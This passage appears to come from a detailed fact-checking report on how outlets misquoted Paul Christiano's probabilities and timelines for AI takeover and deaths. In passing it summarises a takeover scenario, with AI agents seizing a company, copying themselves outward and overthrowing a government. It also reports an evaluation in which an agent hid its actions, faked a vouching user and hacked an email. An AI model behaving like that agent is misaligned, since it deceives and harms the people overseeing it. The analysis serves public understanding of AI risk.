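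For the same reason, the 20% can't be compared directly with the 10% that Christiano gave Patel. A war caused by misaligned AI would count towards Shlegeris's figure even if no AI system took power. A takeover that left daily life undisturbed for some months would count towards Christiano's figure but not Shlegeris's. The two men could therefore agree about takeovers and still give these two numbers. The difference between the numbers is only weak evidence about who wrote the sentence, and the link to the post is much stronger evidence.

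"Enslaved" is also a stronger word than those Christiano used in the lecture. He described people who could no longer decide what happens on Earth and could not stop the systems that decided it. Slavery usually means being owned or forced to work, and his explanation of a takeover, as Wells quoted it, includes neither.

### The Ukrainian and Russian versions

24 Kanal published its Ukrainian article at 11:01 a.m. on 17 November, and the Russian version has the same timestamp. Haidamashko linked to Futurism but not to Gizmodo, so readers had to follow two links to find Shlegeris's name. The table shows how the sentence changed from one article to the next.

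| | Dellinger, Gizmodo | Wilkins, Futurism | 24 Kanal, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Shlegeris | Christiano | Christiano |
| Form | Quotation | Quotation with the end cut off | Paraphrase |
| Probability | "maybe 20%" | "maybe 20 percent" | "approximately 20 percent" |
| Who would suffer | "you" | "you" | "people" |
| Collateral damage | Bioweapons and wars as examples | No examples | People become "collateral victims" |
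| Source given | Shlegeris's post | None for this sentence | Futurism |

Haidamashko made one improvement by explaining "AI misalignment issues", which Wilkins had left undefined, as a mismatch between the goals of AI and human values. His version is otherwise less precise. He split the sentence in two, with the probability in the first part and the possible fates in the second, which he set in bold. He changed "collateral damage" to people who are "collateral victims", which excludes disruption that harms nobody directly. He also changed "maybe" to "approximately", which sounds more like a measurement than a guess.

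24 Kanal's description for search engines went further, giving 20% as the probability that people would die or end up in slavery because of AI "failures". It left out the collateral damage and so applied the whole 20% to death and enslavement, which account for only part of it. "Failures" also suggests a malfunction, but a misaligned system can pursue the wrong goal without malfunctioning.

The headline put slavery before death, and Haidamashko titled the article's first section "Slaves of artificial intelligence". A picture caption called Christiano "one of the leaders of OpenAI", which makes him sound like an executive rather than a board member. These changes made the warning more dramatic, and the caption gave it more authority than even Wilkins had given it.

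The description also told readers that "journalists criticise his position", but the article does not name any of them. Wilkins was the source for two of the article's points: that Christiano's board seat is at odds with his warnings, and the question of why worried researchers don't do more to stop the work. Haidamashko presented both as his own view and added that he suspected such warnings may serve to distract the public. "Journalists" can therefore only mean Wilkins and perhaps Haidamashko. Dellinger had made a similar criticism, but 24 Kanal did not cite him. Readers would have imagined a wider reaction, and they had no way of knowing that the most alarming words under criticism were not Christiano's.

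The Russian version keeps the 20%, the one-year limit and the wrong speaker, and adds language mistakes. In several places it retains the Ukrainian word *rada*, meaning a council or board, where Russian would have *sovet*. The word is capitalized, and Russian readers know "Rada" as the name of Ukraine's parliament, so the passage about Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023 seems to say that members of parliament met quietly and fired him. The text also spells Christiano's name once as "Krishtianu", the usual Russian form of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo's first name. Software probably did the translation, and nobody appears to have checked it closely.

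### Corrections

Neither Futurism nor 24 Kanal is known to have corrected the attribution. 24 Kanal asks readers to report mistakes by selecting the text and pressing Ctrl+Enter, but readers could not spot this one from the article and its Futurism source alone. A correction by Futurism would not have changed the Ukrainian and Russian texts, which are separate pages.

Christiano's newer one-year estimate, up from 4% in September, became public when Patel released the podcast on the day Wilkins's article appeared. On 17 November, Constantin gave it as "about 10%" in her headline for The Next Web. Within two days, readers could find both 10% and 20% reported as Christiano's latest one-year estimate, and they had to go back to Gizmodo to learn that the 20% was Shlegeris's.

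## Which probabilities and dates did he give, and which did readers get?

In his first lecture, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at about 50% if development went ahead at full speed. Some readers in November saw this estimate with a time frame of about one year, or with no time frame. Others saw it with a different condition, as in EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026), or with no condition.

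Leaving out the condition makes the warning more alarming, because Christiano gave the 50% for an especially dangerous case. Shortening the horizon does too. Leaving out the horizon should make the warning less alarming to a careful reader. Without a date, "a 50% chance of a takeover" means a 50% chance that one ever happens, and the chance within three years can't be higher than that.

### The coin flip

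Futurism published the longest version of the remark. In it, Wilkins quoted Christiano as imagining that developers decide to "build this as quickly as we can, in the easiest way we can". The condition therefore concerns care as well as speed, since the easiest way presumably leaves out difficult safety work. Wells and Dellinger reported only the speed, which is a fair shortening because a company going as fast as it can has little time for difficult precautions.

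| Source | Event | Number | Time horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, first lecture | AI takeover | "Something like a coin flip" | Three years | Developers build as fast as they can, in the easiest way |
| Wells | AI takeover | "Something like a coin flip" | Three years | Development continues as rapidly as possible |
| Dellinger | AI takeover | "Something like a coin flip" | Three years | Labs build as quickly as they can, without intervention |
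| Wilkins, first sentence | "World-ending AI takeover" | At least 50% | "The next year or so" | None |
| Wilkins, quotation | AI takeover | "Something like a coin flip" | None | Same as Christiano's |
| 24 Kanal | AI takeover | About the odds of a coin toss | None | Same as Christiano's |
| EconoTimes | AI takeover | "Near 50%" | Three years | Labs "fail to take proactive steps" |
| Mowshowitz | "Things end disastrously" | 50% | None | "We press ahead as fast as we can" |

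The clearest error is in Wilkins's first sentence. He left out the three-year period and the condition, and he presented 50% as the best case by writing that a coin toss "may be the best odds we get". Christiano gave 50% as the risk if developers raced, and thought slowing down would reduce it. A 50% risk each year would come to 87.5% over three years, and is five times the roughly 10% one-year risk that Christiano gave on the podcast.

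Wilkins may have lost the three-year horizon by copying only Christiano's quotation. The sentence he printed contains no horizon, because Dellinger had given the three years in his own words, outside the quotation marks. Wilkins may then have taken a period from the next quotation in his article, which really did come from Buck Shlegeris and includes "within a year". This is a guess, but it would explain the wording. 24 Kanal translated the coin-flip quotation without adding a horizon, which was safer.

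EconoTimes made a subtler change. It gave the condition as labs that "fail to take proactive steps", whereas Christiano's condition was that they build as fast as they can. A company that kept to its present pace and took no new precautions would meet EconoTimes's condition but not Christiano's. Christiano did not expect companies to build as fast as they can, as Dellinger noted, but many readers will think it quite likely that companies do nothing special, so they could easily mistake 50% for his overall forecast.

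The paraphrase of the condition is loose and misleading, though much less serious than Futurism's mistake. It has some basis, since "the easiest way" does suggest leaving out precautions. The writer, Elias Mercer, also stressed more than any other reporter that the figure was conditional and that the one-year and three-year estimates covered different periods. But he made the remedy look simpler than Christiano did. Mercer mentioned only the labs, while Christiano also hoped that governments would slow development. Mercer also left out Christiano's remark that the risk "remains exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses.

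EconoTimes also described the takeover imprecisely. Mercer described the scenario as people being unable to stop a powerful system "after a failure", which sounds more like an industrial accident than AI systems pursuing their own goals and running things. He ended by pointing readers to "a separate estimate of AI takeover risk", but judging by its URL, the linked article is about AI researcher Alex Turner's estimate of a one-in-three risk that AI kills humanity within ten years. That is not an estimate of takeover risk, since a takeover need not kill everyone.

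Mowshowitz's summary kept the condition but referred to a disastrous ending instead of a takeover and gave no date. His readers could follow links to recordings of all three lectures, and many probably knew the argument already. His sentence is still a poor one to quote alone, because readers could mistake the 50% for Christiano's estimate of the chance that an all-out race would eventually end in disaster.

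Readers could also have gone wrong by combining two accurate headlines. In the headline of Trevor Nichols's report on the second lecture, BetaKit described AI development as "unlikely to slow anytime soon". Someone who had just read that a takeover is a coin flip unless development slows might conclude that the risk was simply 50%. But Christiano's remarks on pace in that lecture were largely about whether technical progress would lose momentum. The coin flip depends on whether developers choose to go as fast as possible, and progress can stay fast even if they don't.

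Dellinger came closest to giving readers both the conditional and the overall risk, because he added the September estimates to the coin flip. He then joked that companies which held back would keep the risk "closer to a dice roll instead of a coin flip". The chance of rolling any one number on a die is about 16.7%, which is close to Christiano's 15% over three years. However, Dellinger described the risk as "total annihilation of humanity", which is not the event Christiano's estimate covered.

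### The one-year figure

Constantin wrote in her headline for The Next Web that Christiano put the risk of a takeover next year "at about 10%". On the podcast he had said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He was giving an order of magnitude, so someone who thought the risk was 7% or 15% could have given the same answer.

"About 10%" is still fair, because Christiano went on to use 10% as a point of comparison, saying the risk would be "significantly more than" that if developers went full speed ahead. Constantin also printed his exact words below her first paragraph, where readers could see how rough the estimate was. EconoTimes gave "a 10% chance" with no "about" and no quotation, which makes a spoken order-of-magnitude estimate look like a calculated result.

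The dates also differ slightly. In a mid-November headline, "next year" would normally mean 2027, but Christiano was talking about the 12 months after the recording. The two periods overlap by more than ten months, so the difference is harmless for an estimate this rough.

Constantin also shortened the condition in the second half of Christiano's answer. He spoke of developers who do not take "precautions that would significantly slow them down", and she wrote of racing ahead "without precautions". A company that took many precautions, but only ones that didn't slow it down, such as testing one model while working on the next, would count as racing under his condition but not under hers. The change probably gave few readers a different idea of the risk.

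Mowshowitz added his own forecast to Christiano's estimate. He wrote that if developers do not slow down significantly, "and it seems likely that we will not", the risk of losing control within the year is more than 10%. The quoted clause is his, and it presents the more dangerous case as the expected one. He quoted Christiano's answer in full just below, so readers could tell the two opinions apart.

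### Headlines that put a takeover "months away"

Gizmodo gave Dellinger's article an alternative title saying that a takeover "could be months away", and the French site Developpez.com wrote in its headline that Christiano feared a takeover was only months away. Both headlines were based on his remark in the first lecture about "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months".

Gizmodo's title is defensible because of the word "could". An event with a 10% chance of happening within a year could be months away, though it could also be years away or never happen. The French headline is less defensible because it describes the takeover Christiano feared as close, when he thought only that it might be.

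Both headlines leave out his statement that "much of the risk is further out". A headline saying only that a takeover was years away would have been just as one-sided, because he immediately added, as Wells reported, that there is "also material risk in the immediate future". Field's headline avoided this problem by referring to a "three-year alarm bell", which covers both the near and the distant risk.

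Christiano's three years are a period in which a takeover might happen at any time or not at all, but they are easy to mistake for the time left before one. Wells quoted him accurately, then asked "And this will take three years?" and answered "Maybe. Maybe less." The question is natural, but it assumes that a takeover is coming and that only the date is uncertain. By Christiano's estimate, even with an all-out race there is about a 50% chance that no takeover happens in those three years.

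Futurism and 24 Kanal applied the months to deaths from AI instead of to takeover risk. Wilkins wrote that Christiano had warned that AI accidents would become the most likely cause of death "in a matter of months", and the article's summary said AI would become one of the leading causes of death "in mere months". 24 Kanal repeated this as "in a few months". Christiano's sentence about accidents has no date in any of the published quotations, and Wilkins probably took the months from the separate remark about takeover risk. The error is large, because AI would have to kill very large numbers of people by the following summer or so to be a leading cause of death within months. Christiano thought there was some risk of that but did not predict it.

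### AI that can take over and AI that does

Patel called his episode "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government". The title is about what AI systems will be able to do. It is rather restrained, because Christiano had mentioned three, six and 12 months, and Patel used the longest. The website 3 Quarks Daily changed the title to refer to AIs that might overthrow the government.

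Changing "can" to "might" turns a claim about what AI systems are able to do into a claim about what may happen. Most armies are able to overthrow their governments but never do. Before AI systems that were able to take over actually did so, they would have to have goals that a takeover serves and an opportunity to act, and people would have to fail to stop them.

In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) summarised the steps Christiano had described on the podcast. A group of AI agents inside a company gains control of the company and copies itself to computers outside. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure that depends on the internet before overthrowing the US government. Häggström wrote that all of this "may plausibly happen within the next 6-12 months" unless people act very quickly, and added that Christiano had stressed how uncertain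 the timing was.

Häggström was right to write about the takeover itself, because Christiano had agreed when Patel asked whether he meant a risk of takeover within that time. 3 Quarks Daily misreports Patel's title, but for the same reason it does not misreport Christiano's opinion. However, readers don't learn that the two probabilities differ. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow, and the overall chance of a takeover at about one in ten. A reader who confused the two would think the risk of takeover was more than three times as high as he did.

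Gibbs wrote in Newsweek that AI "may try to take over", which introduced a third possibility, an attempt that might fail. Every successful takeover involves an attempt of some kind, so attempts must be at least as likely as successes, and "may try" was a weaker claim than Christiano's. This is one of the few changes in the coverage that made the warning milder.

Commentators on AI often talk past each other in the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, listed six different things that people may mean when they say how much time is left:

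- the time until an AI system with particular abilities exists
- the time until AI has some particular effect on the physical world
- the time until the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome
- the time until AI runs AI research with people effectively out of the loop
- the time until a visible takeover, with AI systems clearly in charge
- the time until everyone is dead

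Christiano gave figures for at least two of these, and arguably three. His one-in-three chance of superintelligence applies to the first. The "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in his September statement is close to the point of no return. The takeover he described in Toronto, in which AI systems "call the shots", sounds more like a visible takeover.

Christiano's September estimate of 4% within a year was for passing the point of no return, while his November estimate was for a visible takeover. If the point of no return comes first, then by any given date the world is at least as likely to have passed it as to have seen the takeover. The September figure should therefore have been at least as high as the November one if nothing else had changed, so the different wording can't explain why the November figure was higher. Christiano may also have used the two terms interchangeably,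 in which case both estimates were for the same event.

Mowshowitz summarised the podcast as predicting very rapid progress, with "potential takeover by AIs within 6-12 months". His own view was that humanity losing control of its future during 2027 was "a realistic possibility, although unlikely". That phrase would have described Christiano's 10% more accurately than most of the headlines did.

### What the estimates imply together

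Readers who saw both the coin flip and the 10% may have wondered whether they are compatible. A short calculation shows that they are, though it can't show exactly what Christiano believed.

Suppose first that the 50% is spread evenly over the three years. Dividing by three gives 16.7% a year, but that is too low, because the second year's risk only matters if there was no takeover in the first. If *p* is the risk in each year, the chance of getting through all three is (1 − *p*)³, and this has to equal 50%:

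*p* = 1 − 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 20.6%

At that rate the risk over the first six months would be 10.9%. Now suppose instead that the risk in the first year is 10%. The chance of getting through that year is 90%, and if *q* is the risk in each of the other two years:

0.9 × (1 − *q*)² = 0.5, so *q* ≈ 25.5%

The same method works for the September estimates of 4% over one year and 15% over three.

| | 50% spread evenly | 10% in the first year, 50% in all | September: 4% in the first year, 15% in all |
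|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in the first year | 20.6% | 10% | 4% |
| Risk in each later year, if no takeover has happened yet | 20.6% | 25.5% | 5.9% |
| Share of the three-year risk that falls in the first year | 41% | 20% | 27% |

In all three cases, more than half of the risk comes after the first year, which is another reason to be wary of a headline that mentions only months.

However, the middle column combines figures that rest on different conditions. The matching first-year figure would be the risk in the first year of an all-out race, which Christiano described only as "significantly more than" 10%. If it were 20%, the risk in each later year would be 20.9%, and the danger would be spread almost evenly. If it were 30%, the risk in each later year would be only 15.5%, and most of the danger would come in the first year.

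The result also depends on how literally one takes "something like a coin flip". If the risk is 10% in the first year, a three-year risk of 40% would mean 18.4% in each of the two later years, and a three-year risk of 60% would mean 33.3%. The numbers don't support a narrower range.

A second calculation links the takeover to superintelligence. If no takeover can happen within the year unless superintelligence comes first, then:

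chance of a takeover, given superintelligence = 10% ÷ 33.3% = 30%

Here too the two figures assume different conditions, and matching them raises the result. If both figures assume that developers race, and the one-year takeover risk is then 20%, for example, the result is 60%. If both allow for a slowdown, and the chance of superintelligence falls from a third to 20%, the result is 50%. Dropping the assumption that every takeover needs superintelligence would lower the result. If weaker systems accounted for two of the ten percentage points of takeover risk, the original 30% would fall to 24%.

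The 30% also covers only takeovers before the year is over. If superintelligence arrived in the eleventh month and took over in the fourteenth, that would not count. The chance that people lose control of superintelligence sooner or later would therefore be higher. Patel's summary also suggests this, since it says Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. But several approaches together might do better, so this doesn't give a probability of takeover either.

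These results are useful for checking whether a report is plausible, but a news article should not present any of them as Christiano's estimate. For example, a 10% risk within one year is compatible with a 50% risk within three, but a 50% risk in "the next year or so" doesn't match anything he said.

### Differences that began with Christiano

Some of the variation in the coverage came from Christiano himself. For example, Gizmodo reported six to 12 months and BetaKit reported six to 18, and both were accurate because he changed the period between the first two lectures.

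Christiano's adjectives are harder to interpret than his dates. In November they ranged from "meaningful" and "material" to "exceptionally high". The only guide to any of them is his September statement, where the phrase "meaningful risk" is linked to the footnote with his figures of 4% and 15%, so "meaningful" could mean a risk as low as 4%. He used the word again in Toronto two months later, a week before he put the one-year risk at roughly 10%.

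Articles that kept the adjectives and gave no numbers, such as Field's, avoided misstating any figures but left readers to guess them. The Spider's Web headline, that we could die because of AI, is accurate but gives no number, date or condition, and it would have been equally accurate in any of the previous ten years.

Something similar had happened in 2023, after Christiano gave an interview on the Bankless podcast. Business Insider reported the 10 to 20% chance of a takeover that he gave there, while The Independent published *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'*. Both figures were his, but they were for different events. The post *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out the more detailed estimates that he published around that time: a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of the building of powerful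 AI, and a 46% chance that humanity has by then irreversibly spoiled its future in some way. Takeovers accounted for 11 of the 20 percentage points for most people dying, and wars, terrorism and other causes for the other nine.

Those earlier numbers are not directly comparable with the ones in the headlines of November 2026. The 50% from 2023 covered every kind of "doom" and had no calendar date, so its similarity to the coin flip doesn't show that Christiano's view stayed the same. Nor do the 22% and 10% figures show that he came to think a takeover was less likely, because the 10% was for a single year, while the 22% had no deadline and even included takeovers by later systems that AI itself would build.

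## What does “the most likely reason they will die” mean?

In his first lecture, Christiano said he thought that "for most people in this room, the most likely reason they will die" was an AI accident. The claim is that an AI accident is more likely to kill a typical listener than heart disease, cancer or any other single cause. It can be true even if the listener will probably die of something else, since a chance of about one in five would be enough to make AI the most likely cause. The claim covers the rest of the listener's life, with no specific date.

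Newsweek and Gizmodo based their headlines on Christiano's statement and stayed fairly close to what he said. Two other writers changed it more. Wells wrote in a subtitle that AI "will probably kill most of us", and Wilkins, in Futurism, added "in a matter of months".

### What Christiano meant by an accident

No published quotation from the lecture defines "AI accident". In everyday English the phrase suggests a malfunction, such as a driverless car hitting someone. The summary of the Spider's Web article could easily be read the same way, because it uses the phrase *wypadek z udziałem sztucznej inteligencji* ("an accident involving artificial intelligence"), and Polish news reports often use the same construction for road accidents.

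AI safety researchers use the word "accident" more broadly, for harm that no person intended. They contrast it with misuse, in which someone deliberately uses AI to do harm. Christiano helped establish this usage as a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may come from poor design. In this sense, an AI takeover would be an accident even if the AI planned it carefully, because the people who built the AI did not intend it.

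Field reported an example from the lectures that fits this meaning. In a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in its way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code, and hacked a maintainer's email. The agent was pursuing its task by means that nobody wanted, not malfunctioning in the ordinary sense. Christiano was warning about roughly this behavior in a far more capable system.

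Some cases are hard to classify. A terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen would be misuse, but a war between governments over control of AI could count as either or neither.

### How likely is "most likely"?

Call the chance that a listener dies in an AI accident *p*, and suppose that heart disease causes a share *h* of all other deaths. Everyone dies of something, so the chance of dying of heart disease is *h* × (1 − *p*). AI is the more likely cause if:

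*p* > *h* × (1 − *p*), which is the same as *p* > *h* / (1 + *h*)

In official US figures, heart disease accounts for about 22% of deaths, so the threshold is 0.22 ÷ 1.22, or about 18%. But Christiano was speaking in Toronto. In Canada, the leading cause is cancer, which accounts for about a quarter of deaths and raises the threshold to 20%.

The result also depends slightly on how statisticians group causes. Counting strokes with heart disease would raise the American share to about 27% and the threshold to 21%. Splitting cancer by organ would make heart disease the leading cause in Canada, at about 18%, and lower the threshold there to 15%.

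Age matters more, mainly because it changes *p*. A young listener has decades more than an old one in which an AI accident could happen. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone has a 1% chance of dying in an AI accident each year. The risk would be 45% over 60 years, 18% over 20 years and just under 10% over ten years. By the American figures, AI would then be the most likely cause of death for people with more than about 20 years left to live. Age makes less difference if most of the danger falls within the next few years, because nearly everyone in the audience would still be alive then.

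Age has little effect on *h*. Injuries are the most common cause of death among Americans under 45, but few people die that young. If AI doesn't kill them, most listeners in their twenties will die decades later of the same diseases as everyone else.

Christiano's remark about the people in the room should be about as true of any group of similar age and health. Dellinger joked that it might apply only to people in the AI industry, who have more exposure, but the AI Safety Foundation described the lectures as being for a public audience, and a takeover would not single out people who work with AI.

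### A takeover is not the same as death

Christiano treated losing control of AI and dying from it as separate events. In his September statement, quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he wrote that he would "expect" a loss of control without better alignment, but said only that most people "could" die as a result.

If every fatal AI accident involves a takeover, a listener's chance of dying in such an accident is the chance of a takeover multiplied by the chance of dying if one happens. Christiano's three-year estimate for development at full speed was a 50% chance of a takeover. At that figure, the chance of dying if a takeover happens must exceed 36% for AI to be a more likely cause of death than heart disease in the United States. The table shows the same calculation for other values.

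| Chance of a takeover in the listener's lifetime | Chance of dying, given a takeover, needed to pass heart disease (US) | Needed to pass cancer (Canada) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 25% | 72% | 80% |
| 50% | 36% | 40% |
| 75% | 24% | 27% |

The first row is puzzling because 15% was Christiano's overall estimate in September, and a 15% risk would not make AI the most likely cause of death even if a takeover were certain to kill everyone. But the 15% covered only three years and the sentence about accidents covers a lifetime, so they don't necessarily conflict. Dellinger printed both, and an attentive reader of Gizmodo could have thought they contradicted each other. Christiano must have expected substantial risk after the three years, or have raised his estimate since September, or both.

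He gave no number in the lecture for the chance of dying if a takeover happens. His remark that many deaths were "reasonably likely", which Wells quoted, is consistent with a chance above 36% but does not establish it. A hundred million deaths would be "many", but only a little over 1% of the world's population. The chance would be 36% if, for example, he thought a takeover was 60% likely to cause mass death and that 60% of people would die if it did.

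His 2023 estimates, reproduced in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, are more specific. He put the chance of a takeover at 22% and the chance of one that kills most people at 11%, which implies that about half of all takeovers would kill most people. The share may be higher, since the 11% seems to cover only deaths within ten years of powerful AI being built. If he still put the share at about half in November 2026, a 50% chance of a takeover would give a listener roughly a 25% chance of dying from one, which is above both thresholds.

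Whether those figures pass the threshold also depends on what counts as an "accident". The 11% is well below the threshold, but the 20%, which also counted wars, terrorism and other causes, is just above the American threshold. With a broad enough definition, he could almost have made the same statement in 2023.

### How deadly would a takeover be?

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt also guessed that a takeover would kill, on average, about 50% of the people alive at the time. He put the chance of human extinction at about 25%.

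Greenblatt considered three ways people might die. AI systems might kill people to seize or keep power. Once in power, they might expand industry so fast that the Earth became uninhabitable. They might also want to kill people for its own sake, which he thought unlikely.

The second route would kill everyone if the AI systems cared nothing for people. But Greenblatt argued that keeping people alive would take extremely few of their resources and would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, so even a very slight motive to do so could be enough. He thought such a motive was about 85% likely. One reader who commented on the notes put the likelihood at no more than 10 to 15%, which would imply far more deaths. Much of the disagreement about whether a takeover means death is about how likely the AI systems are to have this motive.

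Greenblatt combined the three routes as follows. Extinction accounts for 25 percentage points. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51%

He called the notes "pretty low-effort" and very speculative. He also counted some things as death that official statistics would not, such as an AI system changing people's minds so much without their consent that they effectively become someone else, so the chance of death in the ordinary sense would be slightly lower. But he pointed out that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and those deaths would count as AI accidents.

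In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagreed with Greenblatt about how the deaths would be distributed. He expected either relatively few deaths or extinction. He reasoned that people would fight back, so industrial expansion could kill them incidentally only if they had lost all their power almost instantly. The difference matters a great deal for the future of humanity, but a listener has the same 50% chance of dying whether a takeover is certain to kill half of all people or has an even chance of killing everyone.

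### Gizmodo's comparison with heart disease and cancer

Dellinger began his article with the three leading causes of death in the United States, heart disease, cancer and unintentional injuries. He then wrote that, according to Christiano, AI "could soon become a deadlier threat than any of them". Christiano's sentence does not include the word "soon". Official rankings also count deaths in a single year, whereas Christiano was talking about lifetimes.

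The probability needed for AI to overtake heart disease is much higher over a lifetime than over one year. Over a lifetime, it is about 18%. In any one year, fewer than 1% of Americans die, and about 0.2% die of heart disease, so a risk slightly above 0.2% would be enough for the average American. For people over 85, it would have to be several percent. At the one-year takeover risk of roughly 10% that Christiano gave Patel, AI would overtake heart disease if a takeover killed more than 2% of people before the year was over. At his September estimate of 4%, it would have to kill more than 5%.

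The comparison is therefore sound if "a deadlier threat" refers to risk, and by Christiano's estimates it probably holds even for the coming year. It fails as a forecast of how many people will die of each cause. By the same estimates, the most likely outcome is that no takeover happens in the next year, heart disease kills about 680,000 Americans again, and AI kills very few. AI can still be the greater risk because a takeover, though less likely, would involve so many more deaths.

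The same distinction shows what is wrong with Futurism's phrase "in a matter of months". If Wilkins meant risk, then by Christiano's estimates AI was probably already the most likely cause of death for most people, and nothing had to change within months to make it so. If he meant the number of deaths, AI would have to kill more than 340,000 Americans in half a year to overtake heart disease. The article's summary uses the phrase "leading causes of death", which suggests the second meaning.

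### The headlines

Gizmodo's headline was the most accurate. It said Christiano had told his audience that an AI accident was "the most likely thing to kill them", which keeps both his ranking of the risk and the people he was talking about, but leaves out his qualifiers "most people" and "I think". The summary below it, that AI "could kill us all pretty soon", is much less precise.

Newsweek told readers in its headline that an AI accident "is most likely reason you will die". It is fair to extend Christiano's claim to most readers, because it doesn't depend on having been in the theatre. But "you" also includes the very old and the seriously ill, whom Christiano's "most people" left out. Gibbs gave Christiano's full sentence, including "I think", directly below the headline.

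Newsweek softened Christiano's sentence in its description for search engines, writing that an AI accident "could be" the most likely cause of death for "many people", where he had said "is" and "most". Spider's Web softened its summary in the same two ways, and its headline said that we could die because of AI, without ranking causes of death.

Wells's subtitle was the least accurate of those based on this sentence alone. "AI will probably kill most of us" requires a probability above 50%, but Christiano's sentence would be true at 18 to 20%. The subtitle also turns his claim that AI is the most likely cause of death for most people into a claim that AI will probably kill most people. The same reasoning would imply that cancer will probably kill most Canadians, when it kills about a quarter of them.

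Christiano's other published remarks don't support the subtitle. Even if a takeover had a 50% chance of happening and was certain to kill everyone, the chance of most people dying would be 50%, and he plainly thought that people might survive. Wells printed the sentence itself further down, but the subtitle also appears as the description when someone shares the link, so some people will have seen only that.

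## Why was Geoffrey Hinton credited, and for whom did Christiano speak?

Hinton received credit for Christiano's forecast mainly because he repeated it in public. On Wednesday 11 November, the day of the last lecture, he called Christiano's time frame terrifying and said he would pass it on to a group of government leaders that Friday. Hinton is much better known than Christiano, and several outlets made him the subject of the story. Two articles are known to have presented the three-year warning as Hinton's, though one explained further down that he was drawing on Christiano's lectures.

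Christiano spoke only for himself. Most headlines identified him by his connection to OpenAI, but a few days later he said on the podcast that he was speaking as a private citizen.

### Hinton as host and fellow speaker

Any account of the lectures should mention Hinton, because they are named after him and he introduced the speaker. In Gizmodo, Dellinger mentioned him as the host and attributed the forecast to Christiano. Constantin's summary used his name only in the event's title. Neither article gives readers reason to think Hinton made the forecast.

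In Forbes Australia, Field credited both men with the warning. She wrote that "together they delivered an alarming warning" and followed this with Christiano's sentence about three years. Hinton's own remarks in her article are about why control is hard and include no date. He said being intelligent is very different from "wanting what we want", and that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

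Field named the speaker of nearly every quotation, so a careful reader can tell the speakers apart, but someone who skims the article may confuse them. The headline links the "Hinton Lectures" with a "three-year alarm bell", and Hinton appears in all three of the article's photographs of the two men, while Christiano appears in one.

### Where the 18 months came from

On 14 November the American site ZeroHedge reported in a headline that the "godfather of AI" was taking an 18-month warning to EU leaders. Hinton had announced that he would deliver such a message, so the headline identified the right messenger, but the 18-month figure was Christiano's. The summary quoted Christiano's lecture directly below Hinton's nickname, so a hurried reader could attribute both the figure and the quotation to Hinton.

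Hinton clearly attributed the 18-month estimate to Christiano. Sanganee (2026) quoted him in *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer*, an article for the Danish tabloid B.T. Hinton said he had been telling people that AI would become smarter than them, perhaps within ten years. Then he went to "Paul's lectures" and heard that it might happen within 18 months. Hinton mentioned his own ten-year estimate to show how much shorter Christiano's was.

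At the October press briefing, Christiano had given 18 months as an outer limit for what AI would be able to do. In the second lecture, he gave the same limit for a takeover. Hinton spoke the day after that lecture and referred to the lectures, so the lecture is the more likely source. But he described AI becoming smarter than people, which is closer to the October remark.

Readers in Benin got a shorter version of Hinton's remark. In *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque*, an article for La Nouvelle Tribune, Noude (2026) began the quotation at "But", which left out Hinton's mention of ten years. The shortened quotation refers to what might happen within 18 months only as "cela" ("that"), which seems to mean the AI takeover in Noude's opening sentence. However, the French has Hinton saying that Christiano "in a way" gave the 18 months, a hedge that the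 Danish lacks.

Noude dated the remark to 11 November but also placed it a few days after the lectures, and both can't be right. The date is more plausible, because Hinton spoke of Friday as still to come. Noude probably took his quotations of Christiano's lecture from Gizmodo, since he began the coin-flip remark at the same point as Dellinger and gave the same condition. He also joined two of Christiano's remarks into one quotation, so that "remains exceptionally high" appears to describe the risk of dying in an AI accident, when Christiano had said it about the risk of a takeover.

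### Headlines that gave Hinton the forecast

B.T.'s headline translates as "Nobel Prize-winning professor warns: AI will kill us in three years". Hinton did not mention three years in the remark B.T. quoted, and the period does not appear in Sanganee's text. The headline also presented a risk as a certainty and a takeover as death. It changed the time horizon too, because the Danish *om tre år* means three years from now, whereas Christiano had said "within" three years.

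Sanganee's text is much more accurate than the headline. Sanganee explains that Hinton's warning was based on Christiano's lectures, and writes that countless people "can" lose their lives if AI takes control. Sanganee credited the British newspaper The Telegraph and linked to its article of 12 November, whose web address includes "could-kill-three-years". B.T. therefore probably added the headline's certainty itself. The address also begins with "godfather-of-ai-to-warn-ministers", so the link between Hinton and the three years may have started with The Telegraph.

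The clearest misattribution came from Pakistan. Daily The Patriot's *AI could cause the end of humanity in the next 3 years* (2026) attributed the claim to a "leading scientist" in its headline and named Hinton in the first sentence. It later said that "Paul Cristiano" had "also warned" of a high risk in the next three years. The word "also" makes one forecast look like two made independently, one of them by a Nobel laureate. This misleads readers more than a wrong name alone would, because agreement between experts is a reason to believe them.

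Daily The Patriot also wrote of AI "overtaking" humans, which usually means surpassing them, whereas Christiano had spoken of a takeover. The article appeared on 14 November but said that Hinton "will present" his concerns in Dublin, where the summit had taken place the day before, so the writer was probably working from an older article. It may have been The Telegraph's, since B.T. and Daily The Patriot both describe Christiano as the founder of the Alignment Research Center and leave out OpenAI.

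| Article | Headline, translated or paraphrased | Whose forecast, according to the text |
|---|---|---|
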